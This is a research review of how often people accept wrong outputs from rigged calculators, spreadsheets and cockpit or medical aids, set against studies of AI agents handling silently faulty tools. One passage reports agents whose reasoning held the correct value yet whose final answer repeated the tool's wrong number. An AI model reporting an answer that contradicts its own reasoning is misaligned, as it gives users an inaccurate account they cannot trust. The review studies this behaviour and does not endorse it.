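# How often people accept wrong calculator and instrument outputs, and what that says about AI agents

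## What does it mean to accept a faulty output, and why compare agents with people?

People who work with calculators, spreadsheets and measuring instruments sometimes accept a wrong result because the device displayed it. For example, a student types 1994 minus 1942 into an on-screen calculator, which displays 60 instead of 52, and the student writes 60. LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) set up this situation in *When calculators lie*. They programmed the calculator to add 15 percent to the answer and round it to a whole number, and they told the students that they were helping to test a tutoring program. Some students saw only the subtraction, while others saw a question about the age of a grandmother born in 1942. Most of those who used the calculator neither re-entered the problem nor corrected the 60.

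Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are now often in the student's position. An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools and acting on what they return. Its tools may be a web search, a program that runs code, a database or another language model. A tool output is anything a tool returns to its user, human or model, such as the 60 on the display or a page of search results. Acceptance means using a wrong output as if it were right, whether or not the user believes it. A student who doubts the 60 but writes it down anyway has accepted it.

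The 60 is also a silent fault, a wrong output that comes with no error message or warning. When a calculator is asked to divide by zero, it usually shows an error, and the user knows to stop. The difference matters for agents too. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as file systems and travel booking, and broke one tool call per run. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 percent of runs when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8 percent when it returned a believable wrong value, such as a number moved by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one item missing.

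Silent faults also occur without an experimenter introducing them. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a research agent whose user asks for an archive's records from a certain year. The archive holds 4,772 matching documents, but the search tool returns at most 20, and its output begins "Found 20 document(s)". Unlike the 60, which anyone can check by subtraction, the true total can't be worked out from this message, so an agent that reports 20 documents has accepted a wrong output with little chance of doing better.

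### Noticing, judging and acting

To end up with 52, the student has to notice that the 60 looks wrong, judge which source is at fault, and act on that judgement. Research on human error has long divided recovery into roughly these steps. *Taxonomy for Human Error and System Fault Recovery from the Engineering Perspective* (Jambon, 1998) lists detection, explanation, and the planning and execution of a recovery. *Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) sets similar steps for language models, which have to detect the failure, work out which tool or input caused it, and choose a way to recover.

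A student who doubts the 60 can't easily tell whether the error is in their typing, the calculator, or their own mental arithmetic. Typing the problem in again tests only for a typing slip. The rigged calculator, which experimenters have programmed to show wrong answers on chosen problems, repeats its error every time, so the student sees 60 again. That rules out a slip and seems to confirm the answer, although a calculator with a consistent fault would show the same thing.

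People can fail at more than one of these steps. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) studied people who supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, with an automated aid that diagnosed its faults. Following such an aid when it is wrong is a commission error. One source of this error is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. The results suggest three routes to the error. Some people don't check all the information that would expose the wrong diagnosis. Others call it up but fail to take it in, which the researchers liken to "looking-but-not-seeing". Both groups miss the problem, while a third group sees the contradiction but discounts it, which is an error of judgement.

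An agent can give a tool's wrong number as its answer even when its reasoning contains the correct one. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered what agents got back from web searches, other models and a code executor, which runs a program and returns what it prints. They then examined runs in which two Qwen models gave the code executor's wrong number as their final answer. The models' reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88 to 96 percent of these runs and contained the correct value in 64 to 73 percent. Two GPT models mentioned a conflict in only 4 and 14 percent of such runs, but the researchers had only summaries of those models' reasoning. It is hard to say which step failed in the Qwen runs. The model may have judged the tool the better source, or it may have concluded that the tool was wrong and still reported its number.

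### What the studies count

Studies measure different steps in accepting a faulty output, so their percentages do not mean the same thing. Kraishan measures whether the agent notices the fault. A second model reads what the agent wrote after the tool output and marks whether the agent treated it as a problem, so an agent that notices the fault but does not write about it is counted as having missed it. LaCour and colleagues measure what they call suspicion, which means that the student types the problem in again, or sees the wrong answer and enters the correct one instead. Yang and colleagues count how often the wrong content appears in the final answer.

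Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, go further in separating the steps. In one of their data-analysis tasks, an agent has to find the store with the highest revenue. The tool returns the right amount, $450,000, but attaches it to the wrong store, while the source table stays intact. A plausibility check would not catch this error, because it only tests size, sign, last digit or units without redoing the calculation. The agent has to look at the table to see that the amount belongs to another store. Tao and Yin record whether the agent flags a discrepancy in its final answer and whether it makes a new, relevant tool call. They separate cases where the agent did neither and adopted the faulty output from cases where it checked and still adopted it. A check can fail to help because, if the fault persists, the second call may also return bad evidence.

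To see how the main measures relate, suppose a user (a person or a model) answers 200 problems alone and gets 160 right, 80 in each half. The user then does them again with a calculator that shows wrong results for all of one half and right results for all of the other. On the 100 problems with wrong outputs, the user's final answer is the calculator's number 40 times, the correct number 56 times, and another wrong number 4 times. The user had solved 24 of those 40 problems correctly alone. The user had typed the problem in a second time in 12 of the 40 cases, and in none of the 4 with another wrong number. On the 100 problems with right outputs, the user rejects the calculator's result 5 times.

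| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| No-tool accuracy | right answers without the tool | 160 of 200, or 80% |
| Adoption rate | wrong outputs that the user carries into the final answer | 40 of 100, or 40% |
| Override rate | the same, but only on problems the user answers correctly without the tool | 24 of 80, or 30% |
| Suspicion | wrong outputs after which the user re-enters the problem or gives the correct answer | 56 + 12 of 100, or 68% |
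| False rejection | right outputs that the user doubts or discards | 5 of 100, or 5% |

Suspicion (68 percent) and adoption (40 percent) add up to 108 percent because a user who types the problem in twice and then writes down the wrong number anyway counts under both. Subtracting suspicion from 100 would give 32 percent, which understates adoption.

The gap between the adoption rate and the override rate comes from the problems that the user cannot solve. The user adopted the calculator's wrong number on 16 of these 20 problems, or 80 percent. This is understandable, since people and models use tools for what they cannot do themselves. The adoption rate averages the solvable and unsolvable problems, weighted by the share of each: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 80% = 40%. A weaker user who had the same habits but could solve only half the problems without the tool would have an adoption rate of 55 percent.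 Yang and colleagues therefore report both figures, and they count an item as solved without the tool when at least two of three attempts are correct. LaCour and colleagues have no equivalent measure for people. Their control group used a working calculator, so it is unknown which of the students who accepted 60 would have got 52 with pencil and paper.

The other measures have to be read alongside false rejection, because a user who distrusts every output has an adoption rate of zero but is useless. Kraishan's agents reported a problem in 58.8 percent of runs with silent faults, but also in 26.8 percent of runs where the tool call had succeeded, so only about 32 percentage points of the first figure can be attributed to the fault.

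*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) points out that bad feedback can be expected to lower performance, and that it is more informative to compare the agent with one that receives no evidence from its tools. The user in the example gets 80 of 100 problems right alone and 56 of 100 with wrong outputs. Over all 200 problems, half of them with wrong outputs, the calculator still lowers the number of right answers from 160 to 151, if every false rejection ends in a mistake. If only one output in a hundred were wrong, the same habits would give about 95 percent right answers, compared with 80 percent alone.

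### The assumption that people check

Papers on agents already contain claims about people, usually in passing. For example, Sun and colleagues begin their calculator experiment by writing that people use tools "with a rough expectation of what correct results should look like", and so spot outputs that are obviously wrong. Their example is 120 times 131, which a person can expect to be "around 10,000" and to end in zero.

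The exact product is 15,720, so the expected figure is more than a third too low. People could still use it to notice that 157,200 is ten times too large, and they could use the rule about the final zero to reject 15,721. Neither check would help them notice that 12,720 is wrong. Rounding 131 to 130 gives 15,600, which is much closer and takes very little extra work, but people may not do even that much when they have a calculator in front of them.

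Sun and colleagues tested five language models on the calculator problems but no people, so their claims about people are assumptions. They also assume that a flipped sign and a wrong last digit are probably the errors people notice most easily. The 60 is a small test of both assumptions. A student who expects about 50 has no strong reason to reject 60. The last digit shows that 60 is wrong, since 4 minus 2 is 2, but most students accepted it. LaCour and colleagues also write that students "almost never" estimate an answer before calculating, but they cite a 1982 teaching experiment with sixth-graders, which is weak evidence about adults.

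Kraishan starts from nearly the opposite picture, of an inattentive operator rather than a competent checker. The discussion of missed faults compares the agents with operators in human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, who accept wrong automated output because nothing in its presentation marks it as wrong. Both pictures may be accurate for some people and some errors. But neither includes how often a given group of people catches a given kind of fault, and without that rate there is no basis for comparing people with agents.

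### Three uses of a human baseline

The rate at which people accept faulty outputs can serve as a standard for agents to reach, as a description of what agents would replace, or as a source of remedies. Each use requires different evidence.

Human performance is a fair standard for agents only if both take the same test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving both identical tasks, instructions, response formats and access to tools, and using a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The calculator experiments don't meet that standard because their participants were undergraduates at two American universities who took part for course credit. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) argues that any claim of "human-level" performance depends on the benchmark and on whom the researchers sampled. It recommends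 placing a system on the whole distribution of human performance instead of comparing it with an average. The human standard may also be low when tools are faulty. If most people accept the 60, an agent that accepts it slightly less often beats the human baseline but is still too unreliable to handle accounts unsupervised.

If an agent is to take over a bookkeeper's work, it is more useful to compare it with bookkeepers than with a representative sample of people. The bookkeepers should have their own software, their usual deadlines, and whatever review their work normally gets. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on which models build AI agents, notes that baselines of this sort are rare and includes a small one. Two people attempted each task separately. They could question the same simulated business user as the model, had a soft limit of four hours, and were scored in the same way. The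 model did worse than the stronger of the two on most tasks. The comparison did not involve faulty tools, but the human participants were allowed an AI coding assistant. This matters for any such comparison because the person an agent would replace may already be passing on a model's mistakes.

The human baseline can suggest remedies for models even without matched scores. Sun and colleagues based two of their prompts for models on human practice. One is a disclaimer like those chatbots show their users. The other is a checklist based on human rules of thumb, which asks whether the sign, the magnitude, the last digit and then all the digits are correct. Whether a borrowed habit works should depend on why the error happens. An easier check may help a student who skips checking because it is a nuisance, but it would not obviously help a model that has already written the correct value in its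 reasoning and then reports the faulty one.

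## How often do people accept answers from a rigged calculator?

Students who see a wrong answer on a rigged calculator usually show no sign of doubting it. LaCour and colleagues ran three studies with 482 undergraduates, 362 of whom had a calculator that displayed wrong answers to chosen problems. Those students saw a wrong answer 930 times and showed suspicion 311 times (33 percent), either by typing the problem in again or by entering the correct answer instead. The rate of suspicion ranged from 7 percent for a division problem with a modest error to 61 percent for a simple subtraction problem with a very large one.

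### The calculator and the problems

In the first study, 240 students at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette each answered six arithmetic problems with an on-screen four-function calculator, which was rigged for half of them. They also took two numeracy tests with a total of 28 questions on topics such as risk, fractions, graphs and probability. There was no time limit. The researchers provided no scratch paper but let students write on their consent forms, and some did.

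The rigged calculator gave right answers to the first two problems so that students could get used to it. It gave wrong answers only to the third and fifth. For the third, 1994 minus 1942, it displayed 60 instead of 52. For the fifth, 6,766 divided by 12, it displayed 648 instead of 563.83. Half of the students saw bare arithmetic, and the other half saw everyday questions about a grandmother's age and the price of one credit hour for a student who had paid $6,766 for four three-credit classes. For half of the students, the calculator waited four seconds before it displayed an answer. The researchers hoped the wait would tempt them to try the problem in their heads.

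So few students reacted in Study 1 that the researchers looked for an error that more people would notice. In pilot studies with 61 people they tried adding 30, 60, 90 and 120 percent to the right answer, and only 120 percent raised suspicion substantially. They used that error in Studies 2 and 3, at Texas Tech University, where all 242 students had rigged calculators. The grandmother's age now came out as 114. (In describing Study 2 the paper gives the grandmother's birth year as 1945, which must be a slip. A birth year of 1945 would have put 108 on the display, and only 1942 gives 114.)

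Studies 2 and 3 also included two new problems in which the displayed answer broke a rule of arithmetic. The calculator showed −63 instead of 63 for −9 times −7, and 3.45 instead of 0.45 for 0.5 times 0.9. A student can reject both without working out the right answer, because two negative numbers have a positive product and half of 0.9 can't be more than 0.9. Study 3 repeated Study 2 with a prize for good performance.

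LaCour and colleagues counted a student as having used the calculator only if the student typed in the whole problem and pressed the equals key. Some students evidently did the easier problems in their heads. In Study 2, for example, 48 of the 120 students did not use the calculator for −9 times −7. The suspicion rates therefore cover only students who chose to rely on the calculator.

Of the 120 students with a working calculator, 2 typed the subtraction in twice and none typed the division in twice. Students who re-entered a rigged problem were therefore almost always reacting to the wrong number rather than re-entering it out of habit. Judging by re-entry, students rarely rejected correct answers.

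### How many students showed suspicion

The table shows how many of the students who used the calculator on each problem showed suspicion. The last row covers every student who had a rigged calculator.

| Problem (right answer) | Displayed answer | Study 1: 15% added | Study 2: 120% added | Study 3: 120% added, prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 − 1942 (52) | 60 in Study 1, then 114 | 20 of 94 (21.3%) | 53 of 87 (60.9%) | 53 of 96 (55.2%) |
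| 6,766 ÷ 12 (563.83) | 648 in Study 1, then about 1,240 | 8 of 109 (7.3%) | 16 of 110 (14.5%) | 28 of 94 (29.8%) |
| −9 × −7 (63) | −63 | not included | 42 of 72 (58.3%) | 29 of 75 (38.7%) |
| 0.5 × 0.9 (0.45) | 3.45 | not included | 26 of 99 (26.3%) | 36 of 94 (38.3%) |
| Reported suspicion at the end | | 4 of 120 (3.3%) | 47 of 120 (39.2%) | 54 of 122 (44.3%) |

This report recalculates the percentages from the counts because two printed figures for Study 3 don't match them. The paper gives 52.21 percent for 53 of 96, and 38.30 percent for 28 of 94. The 38.30 percent figure matches the count for 0.5 times 0.9, which is 36 of 94, so it was probably printed in the wrong place.

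With all problems combined, the suspicion rate was 14 percent in Study 1, 37 percent in Study 2 and 41 percent in Study 3. The rates for single problems were less stable. Studies 2 and 3 had the same design apart from the prize, yet suspicion doubled from 15 to 30 percent on the division problem and fell from 58 to 39 percent on the problem with the wrong sign. Each rate comes from about a hundred students or fewer, so chance could easily move it by ten percentage points either way. No single one is a reliable estimate of how often people catch a wrong sign or a wrong quotient.

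Students could report suspicions on a final page that thanked them and invited feedback about their experience but did not mention the calculator. A student who had noticed something odd could easily have left it out. Even so, 141 of the 242 students in Studies 2 and 3 reported no suspicion, although most had seen several badly wrong answers and all believed they were helping to test a new program.

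These figures are not acceptance rates, because LaCour and colleagues do not report how many students entered the number the calculator displayed. Some suspicious students may have entered it after typing the problem in twice, so acceptance may have been more common than the table suggests.

The coding could also have missed a few students who rejected the calculator's answer. It counted an override only if the student entered the correct answer, which the researchers gave as 52. CSIRO's *Do you trust your calculator too much*, a popular account by Australia's national science agency, notes that the grandmother could also have been 51, presumably because her birthday might have fallen later in the year. A student who saw 60 and entered 51 had overruled the calculator but would not have been counted.

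### Larger errors and real-world wording

In these studies, people noticed larger errors more often than smaller ones only when the problem had a real-world setting.

In Study 1 the wording made no measurable difference, which is unsurprising because 60 is an ordinary age for a grandmother. In Study 2 real-world wording multiplied the odds of suspicion by about eight. The odds are the chance that a student shows suspicion divided by the chance that the student does not, and the estimate comes from a logistic regression, a statistical model of how each factor changes those odds. In Study 3 real-world wording also raised the odds, by an estimated factor of more than 100. An estimate that extreme from 90 students is good evidence that the wording increased suspicion, but not of how much.

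LaCour and colleagues analysed the three studies together, leaving out the students whose calculator had the four-second delay. Students who saw bare arithmetic were no more likely to be suspicious with 120 percent added than with 15 percent added. Suspicion rose with the larger error only among students who saw the real-world versions. Hardly anyone lives to 114, so that answer looks wrong as an age. To suspect it as the answer to a bare subtraction, a student would have to notice that two years in the same century can't be more than 99 years apart.

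One weakness of the comparison is that students in Louisiana got the small errors and students in Texas got the large ones. But if the Texas students had simply been more alert, they should have been more suspicious with both kinds of wording, and they were not more suspicious with bare arithmetic. A more serious limit is that only two problems came in both versions. The result could depend largely on the problem about the grandmother, whose age almost anyone can judge, and less on the tuition problem, which requires some idea of what a credit hour costs.

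Students were not consistently better at noticing answers that broke a rule than answers that were merely too large, although the researchers had expected them to be. Over Studies 2 and 3 together, 71 of 147 calculator users, or 48 percent, showed suspicion when the product of two negative numbers came out negative. When the calculator gave 3.45 as the product of 0.5 and 0.9, 62 of 193, or 32 percent, did. About half of the students who saw the flipped sign thus showed no suspicion, though Sun and colleagues had assumed it was one of the easiest errors to spot.

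### Difficulty and numeracy

In all three studies, students were more suspicious of the subtraction than of the division. LaCour and colleagues attribute this to difficulty. Many students can work out 1994 minus 1942 in their heads, but few can divide 6,766 by 12 that way. Students could still reject 648 with an estimate, because 12 times 600 is 7,200, so the right answer must be below 600.

Difficulty is a reasonable explanation, but the design doesn't separate it from other differences between the problems. The division always came after the subtraction, and its wrong answers looked less absurd in the real-world version. Among students with a working calculator, 16 of 120 got the division wrong, compared with 3 of 120 for the subtraction. Some of the students who accepted a wrong quotient may have been unsure which number to divide by which, and so had no firm expectation to check the calculator's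 answer against.

The evidence from the two rule-breaking problems is weaker than the paper suggests. LaCour and colleagues write that students in Study 3 were less suspicious of 3.45 than of −63 because the decimal problem was harder. But the rates were almost the same, at 38.3 and 38.7 percent. The claim depends on a regression that includes only the 63 students who used the calculator on both problems. The regression's estimate is extremely large, with a printed standard error of zero, which usually means the model failed to fit the data properly.

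Numeracy predicted suspicion in every study. Each extra point on the 28-question test raised the odds of suspicion by about 22 percent in Study 1 and about 13 percent in Study 2. By these estimates, if one student has a 20 percent chance of showing suspicion, a student who scored 4.5 points higher, about one standard deviation, would have a 30 to 38 percent chance. The more numerate student would still be more likely than not to let the wrong answer pass.

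More numerate students were no less likely to use the calculator, even for problems as easy as −9 times −7, so their advantage appeared after they saw the wrong number. LaCour and colleagues distinguish between deliberately checking an answer and noticing without checking that it looks wrong. They designed the studies around this kind of noticing and propose that numeracy makes it more likely. The data are consistent with this, but they would look much the same if numerate students deliberately checked more often.

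In Times Higher Education's *Students fail to spot simple calculator errors* (2019), one of the researchers said the experiment demonstrates that students mistake the benefits of technology for an increase in their own ability. The paper itself mentions this only as an idea from research on search engines. None of the three studies asked students to rate their own ability, so they did not test this idea.

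On another problem in Studies 2 and 3, the calculator worked correctly. Students had to simplify −5.25², which by convention means the negative of 5.25 squared, or −27.5625. Only 16 of 242 students got it right. Most typed in 5.25 times 5.25 and then wrongly decided that the result should be positive. Others multiplied −5.25 by −5.25 and accepted the positive product. A plausibility check would not have caught either mistake, because the display showed the number the students expected. LaCour and colleagues programmed false answers to imitate situations like this, in which a typing slip or a wrong procedure produces a bad result on a working device.

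### What made no difference

The four-second delay did not make students more suspicious or reduce their calculator use. Earlier experiments had found that people switch to mental arithmetic when a calculator is slow, but in one of them, by Walsh and Anderson, participants' pay depended on their speed. The students in Study 1 had no time limit, so the delay carried no penalty. With only 28 suspicious responses in the whole study, a modest effect of the delay could also have gone undetected.

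Offering a prize in Study 3 didn't make students more suspicious of the calculator either. Before the students began, the researchers told them that 12 people, drawn at random from the top 15 percent of performers, would each receive a $5 gift card. These students averaged 16.6 on the numeracy tests, compared with 14.4 in the first two studies, which the researchers take as a sign that the prize motivated them. They conclude that a lack of motivation does not explain the low rates of suspicion.

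The prize was too small to support that conclusion. With 122 students and 12 gift cards, each student had on average about a one in ten chance of winning $5, so the prize was worth about 50 cents per student. The higher test scores might also reflect a different group of students, because everyone in Study 3 was offered the prize. The result shows that a token reward does not make people catch more wrong answers, but not how the same students would behave with a tax return or a drug dose.

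LaCour and colleagues found that students who had been suspicious of the calculator's wrong answer to the subtraction problem used it about as often as everyone else on the problems that followed. In Study 2, students who had been suspicious of the first two wrong answers were not reliably more suspicious of the next two. In Study 3 they were, but that estimate comes from the same small regression that produced the implausible result for difficulty. Many students may have treated a wrong answer as a one-off, perhaps their own typing mistake, rather than as evidence about the calculator.

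The situation was also unusual, and the cover story about testing a tutoring program could have made students either more or less likely to question wrong answers. A program still in development might be expected to contain bugs, which should have put them on their guard. But they had nothing to lose from a wrong answer and could reasonably regard errors in the software as someone else's problem.

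### Earlier experiments with skilled estimators

Researchers in mathematics education had rigged calculators decades earlier to study people who are good at estimating. *An Investigation into the Effect of Motivation on Learning Computational Estimation* (Craghead, 1991) describes an experiment, reported in 1980, in which Reys, Bestgen, Rybolt and Wyatt altered a calculator to give wrong answers. Students and adults who were good estimators estimated an answer and then checked it on the calculator. They usually accepted the calculator's answer and assumed their own estimate was wrong.

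These participants were almost certainly skilled estimators. To find good estimators, the same group of researchers gave a 55-item estimation test to more than 1,200 students in grades 7 to 12 and to selected adults. But Craghead's account of how the participants responded to the rigged calculator is second-hand, and it doesn't include the number of participants, the size of the error or the rate of acceptance. "Usually" could mean 55 percent or 95 percent. The size of the error matters because a good estimate can be several percent off. Someone who estimates 5,000 and sees 5,400 has good reason to believe the calculator, but it would be much more surprising if they also believed 9,000.

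The experiment nevertheless adds something that LaCour and colleagues could not observe, because the estimators had worked out their own answers only moments before seeing the display. Most of LaCour and colleagues' students probably never had an answer of their own to compare with it. If Craghead's account is right, the estimators failed at the second step in catching an error, judging which source is wrong. The instructions may have encouraged this, since telling people to check an estimate with a calculator implies that the calculator is more reliable.

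LaCour and colleagues say that two earlier works used a rigged calculator to test how far highly numerate people defer to the device. The first, *Developing Computational Estimation Materials for the Middle Grades* (Reys, 1984), is the final report of a project that mainly produced estimation lessons for grades 6 to 8. The second, *The Authority of the Calculator in the Minds of College Students*, a 1998 article by Glasgow and Reys, is closer to their study because it also concerns college students. LaCour and colleagues give no sample, error size or acceptance rate for either work, so neither can be compared with the 2019 figures.

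The older work and the newer studies are consistent about the effect of skill, although they may seem to conflict. LaCour and colleagues compared students with one another and found that the more numerate ones were more often suspicious. Reys and his co-authors looked only at skilled people and found that most of them still deferred to the calculator. These findings can both be true if skill makes people somewhat more likely to be suspicious but the rate stays low.

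### Choosing between one's own answer and the calculator's

McCulloch, Kenney and Keene (2013), in *What to Trust*, asked high-school students directly about the judgement that the estimators had to make. They surveyed all 111 students who were taking Advanced Placement calculus, a college-level course, at four schools in the northeastern United States. The students had to imagine that they had solved a problem on their own and then got a different solution when they checked it with a graphing calculator, and to say which answer they would trust and why.

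Sixty students (54 percent) chose the calculator's answer, 39 (35 percent) chose their own, and 12 (11 percent) would not commit to either. The students were answering a hypothetical question, not using a rigged calculator. The 54 percent is not an acceptance rate for wrong answers, because the question did not specify whether the student or the calculator was wrong. With a working calculator, the mistake will often be the student's, and trusting the calculator is then the right choice. The question also did not specify whether the students were doing homework or taking an exam, where they might have no time to investigate.

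Students who trusted the calculator and students who trusted themselves often gave the same reasons. The most common was the risk of a careless mistake, which 58 of the 111 mentioned. Those who trusted the calculator meant slips in their written work, while those who trusted themselves meant typing errors, such as a missing parenthesis. One of the latter admitted to "finger-calculator problems". Neither group was suggesting that the calculator itself might compute wrongly. Even the students who rejected its answer mostly blamed their own typing, and someone who thinks that way would probably respond to a rigged calculator by typing the problem in again.

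Of the 111 students, 43 said they would check their work before deciding, and some of them had also mentioned careless mistakes. If the check found no mistakes, 22 of the 43 would go with the calculator, 14 would go with their own answer, and 7 would still trust neither. Checking first is clearly better than deferring at once, but a student who checks correct written work and then goes with a rigged calculator still ends up with a wrong answer.

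The choice had no detectable link with gender, the teacher's rating of the student's ability, or how comfortable the student felt using the calculator. Five students said they would trust the calculator because they doubted their own mathematics, but their teachers rated three of them among the stronger students in the class. Six trusted their own answer because they were confident in their mathematics, and none of them had a top rating. These numbers are tiny, but they are a reason not to assume that people confident enough to overrule a calculator are better at mathematics.

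Some students did more than choose the calculator's answer. One wrote that they would "try to change my work to match the calculator answer". McCulloch, Kenney and Keene (2012) report in *My Answers Don't Match!*, an article for teachers about the same survey, that they have seen students do this in their other research. These students altered their written steps until the steps led to the calculator's result, even when they knew the changes were mathematically wrong. Others ignored the calculator's answer and moved on to the next problem. Altered working is a particularly troublesome form of acceptance because it destroys the evidence that a teacher or colleague could have used to find the error.

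Of the 60 students who chose the calculator, 13 did so because they believed it does not make mistakes. Calculators that have not been rigged also make some. McCulloch and colleagues suggest that teachers have their classes enter (10¹⁵ + 3 − 10¹⁵) × 100 on a common graphing calculator. The right answer is 300, but the calculator does not keep enough digits to store 10¹⁵ + 3 exactly, so it drops the 3 and displays 0 with no error message. Re-entering the expression to check for a typing error would give 0 again, but subtracting 10¹⁵ before adding the 3 would give 300.

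## Do professionals catch wrong spreadsheets and instrument readings?

Professionals also accept wrong outputs, sometimes when contradicting evidence is on the same screen or page. Pilots in a flight simulator shut down an engine because of a false fire message, and doctors in one Swedish region left 36 of a computer's 89 false diagnoses uncorrected. Experience makes people harder to mislead in some tasks but has no measurable effect in others.

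In the spreadsheet experiments, researchers ask participants to search a sheet for errors. Participants in the cockpit and medical experiments instead use an instrument's output while they do another job, much as the students with rigged calculators did. The spreadsheet results probably overstate what the same people would catch in ordinary use, because the participants were told to check.

### Searching a spreadsheet for errors

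A wrong formula in a spreadsheet usually gives no warning. Aurigemma and Panko (2010) point out in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* that a programming error often makes a program crash, while a spreadsheet error usually just produces an incorrect number.

Spreadsheet errors are common. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reviews 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone and made errors in an average of 3.9 percent of cells. At that rate, if errors are independent, a final figure that depends on 100 cells has a 98 percent chance of relying on at least one wrong cell. Errors seem to persist even when the stakes are real. Auditing firms and other inspectors examined 85 spreadsheets that organisations were using, typically spending several days on each, and found errors in 94 percent.

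Researchers measure how well people find spreadsheet errors by planting known errors and asking participants to look for them. Galletta and colleagues did this in 1993 and 1997, as did Panko in 1999. According to *Thinking is Bad* (2008), individual inspectors in these experiments found 50 to 60 percent of the planted errors, although they looked at every formula. Students in Howe and Simkin's 2006 experiment found about two-thirds. Panko's average for nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants is 60 percent.

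An inspector who finds 60 percent of errors will rarely find every error in a spreadsheet. If a sheet contains five errors and the inspector has a 60 percent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all five is about 8 percent.

Warren Anderson tested more experienced users for a 2004 master's thesis, which Aurigemma and Panko describe. His 65 participants, who had used spreadsheets for an average of 6.8 years, searched a sheet with 15 planted errors. They found 37 percent of the errors on average, and nobody found them all. More than half noticed a formula that left out a variable, or one that contained the number 25 instead of a reference to cell C25. But only 32 percent noticed a typing error in the data, 15 percent a number stored as text, and 6 percent an error in a lookup formula. Anderson's spreadsheet contained different errors from those in the other experiments, so these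 results don't show that experience makes people worse at finding errors.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones, so Aurigemma and Panko used spreadsheets that business students had built from a written description of a company's finances. They gave 44 of these sheets, with 97 errors in total, to other students, who each inspected one. (The paper also gives the number of inspectors as 33, but 44 fits the design.) The inspectors knew only that their sheet might contain errors. They found 54 of the 97 errors (56 percent), close to the results with planted errors.

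The students found 69 percent of the errors that the builders made while entering a formula or number, but only 48 percent of the errors in the builders' plans. A builder can enter a wrong plan without making a mistake, so an inspector has to know what the formula should have calculated to spot the error. Aurigemma and Panko had five students run Excel's error checker and a commercial checking program on the same spreadsheets. These students judged that the programs usefully flagged an error in only 5 of 970 opportunities.

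Teams find more errors than individuals, though fewer than one might expect. In Panko's 1999 experiment, individuals found 63 percent of the errors and teams of three found 83 percent. If three people searched independently and every error were equally hard to find, they would together find 95 percent. One likely reason for the shortfall is that people tend to miss the same errors.

Experience with spreadsheets had little effect in these studies. Panko reports that the more experienced participants in Galletta and colleagues' 1993 experiment finished their inspections faster but found no more errors. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) describes a similar result for people building spreadsheets. Panko and Sprague found no statistically significant differences in error rates between undergraduates, MBA students with little or no development experience, and MBA students with at least 250 hours of it.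 However, the experienced group made errors in 1.1 percent of cells, about half the rate of the other two groups, and it had only 17 members, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

People who build spreadsheets tend to be confident in them. In an unpublished study that Panko mentions, developers often said they did not see how their spreadsheets could contain an error, because they had spent "so much time" testing them. When the researchers asked whether testing took 20 to 40 percent of their time, the share Panko thinks is likely to be necessary, they typically replied that this would be crazy. Panko's explanation is that people know about the errors they fix but have no idea how many remain. That would also make it hard for them to learn from experience how good they are at checking.

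Outside the laboratory, most spreadsheets are never thoroughly checked for errors, so the people who rely on them usually have to accept the results as given. In Aurigemma and Panko's experience, a commercial inspection takes a team of three to five people about 50 hours each, and they cite surveys in which extensive testing was rare.

### A wrong average that economists relied on

For three years, economists and politicians relied on an average that came from a faulty spreadsheet formula. *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, reported that in 20 advanced economies since the Second World War, growth averaged −0.1 percent a year when public debt was above 90 percent of gross domestic product. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the paper to argue for reducing public debt.

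Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the figure and could not. Reinhart and Rogoff then sent him their working spreadsheet. One formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Herndon published the finding with Michael Ash and Robert Pollin in *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (2013). They calculated average growth of 2.2 percent in the high-debt category.

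The formula error accounted for only about 0.3 percentage points of the difference. Herndon, Ash and Pollin attributed the rest to years of data that Reinhart and Rogoff had left out, and to the equal weight Reinhart and Rogoff gave each country regardless of how many years it had spent in the high-debt category. Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged the error but defended their method. The case is therefore more useful for showing how a spreadsheet error survives than for showing how much damage one can do.

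Most readers of the paper had no realistic way to catch the error. They saw the average but not the spreadsheet, and they couldn't tell from the average that five countries were missing. A plausibility check would not have helped much either, because growth is often near zero in a bad year.

Even readers with the spreadsheet in front of them might have missed the mistake. One of the errors Anderson planted was also a formula that covered an incomplete range. Only 52 percent of his experienced users found it, although they were looking for errors. Herndon had an advantage over both groups because he had calculated the average himself and knew the published figure did not match.

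### Commission and omission errors in the cockpit

An automated aid can cause commission errors by giving a false message and omission errors by giving none. A pilot who misses a fault because the warning system did not report it makes an omission error. Omission errors are harder to guard against in one respect, because no message prompts the pilot to check anything.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both kinds in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a marker on a moving target with a joystick, and press the correct button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group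 that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always accurate.

There were 100 events. The aid failed to report six of them and gave a wrong instruction at six others. Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the unreported events, while students without it missed only 3 percent of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 percent of the time. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. (The NASA report also states that students with the aid handled 65 percent of the unreported events correctly. Its own averages imply 59 percent, so someone may have copied the figure for commission errors by mistake.)

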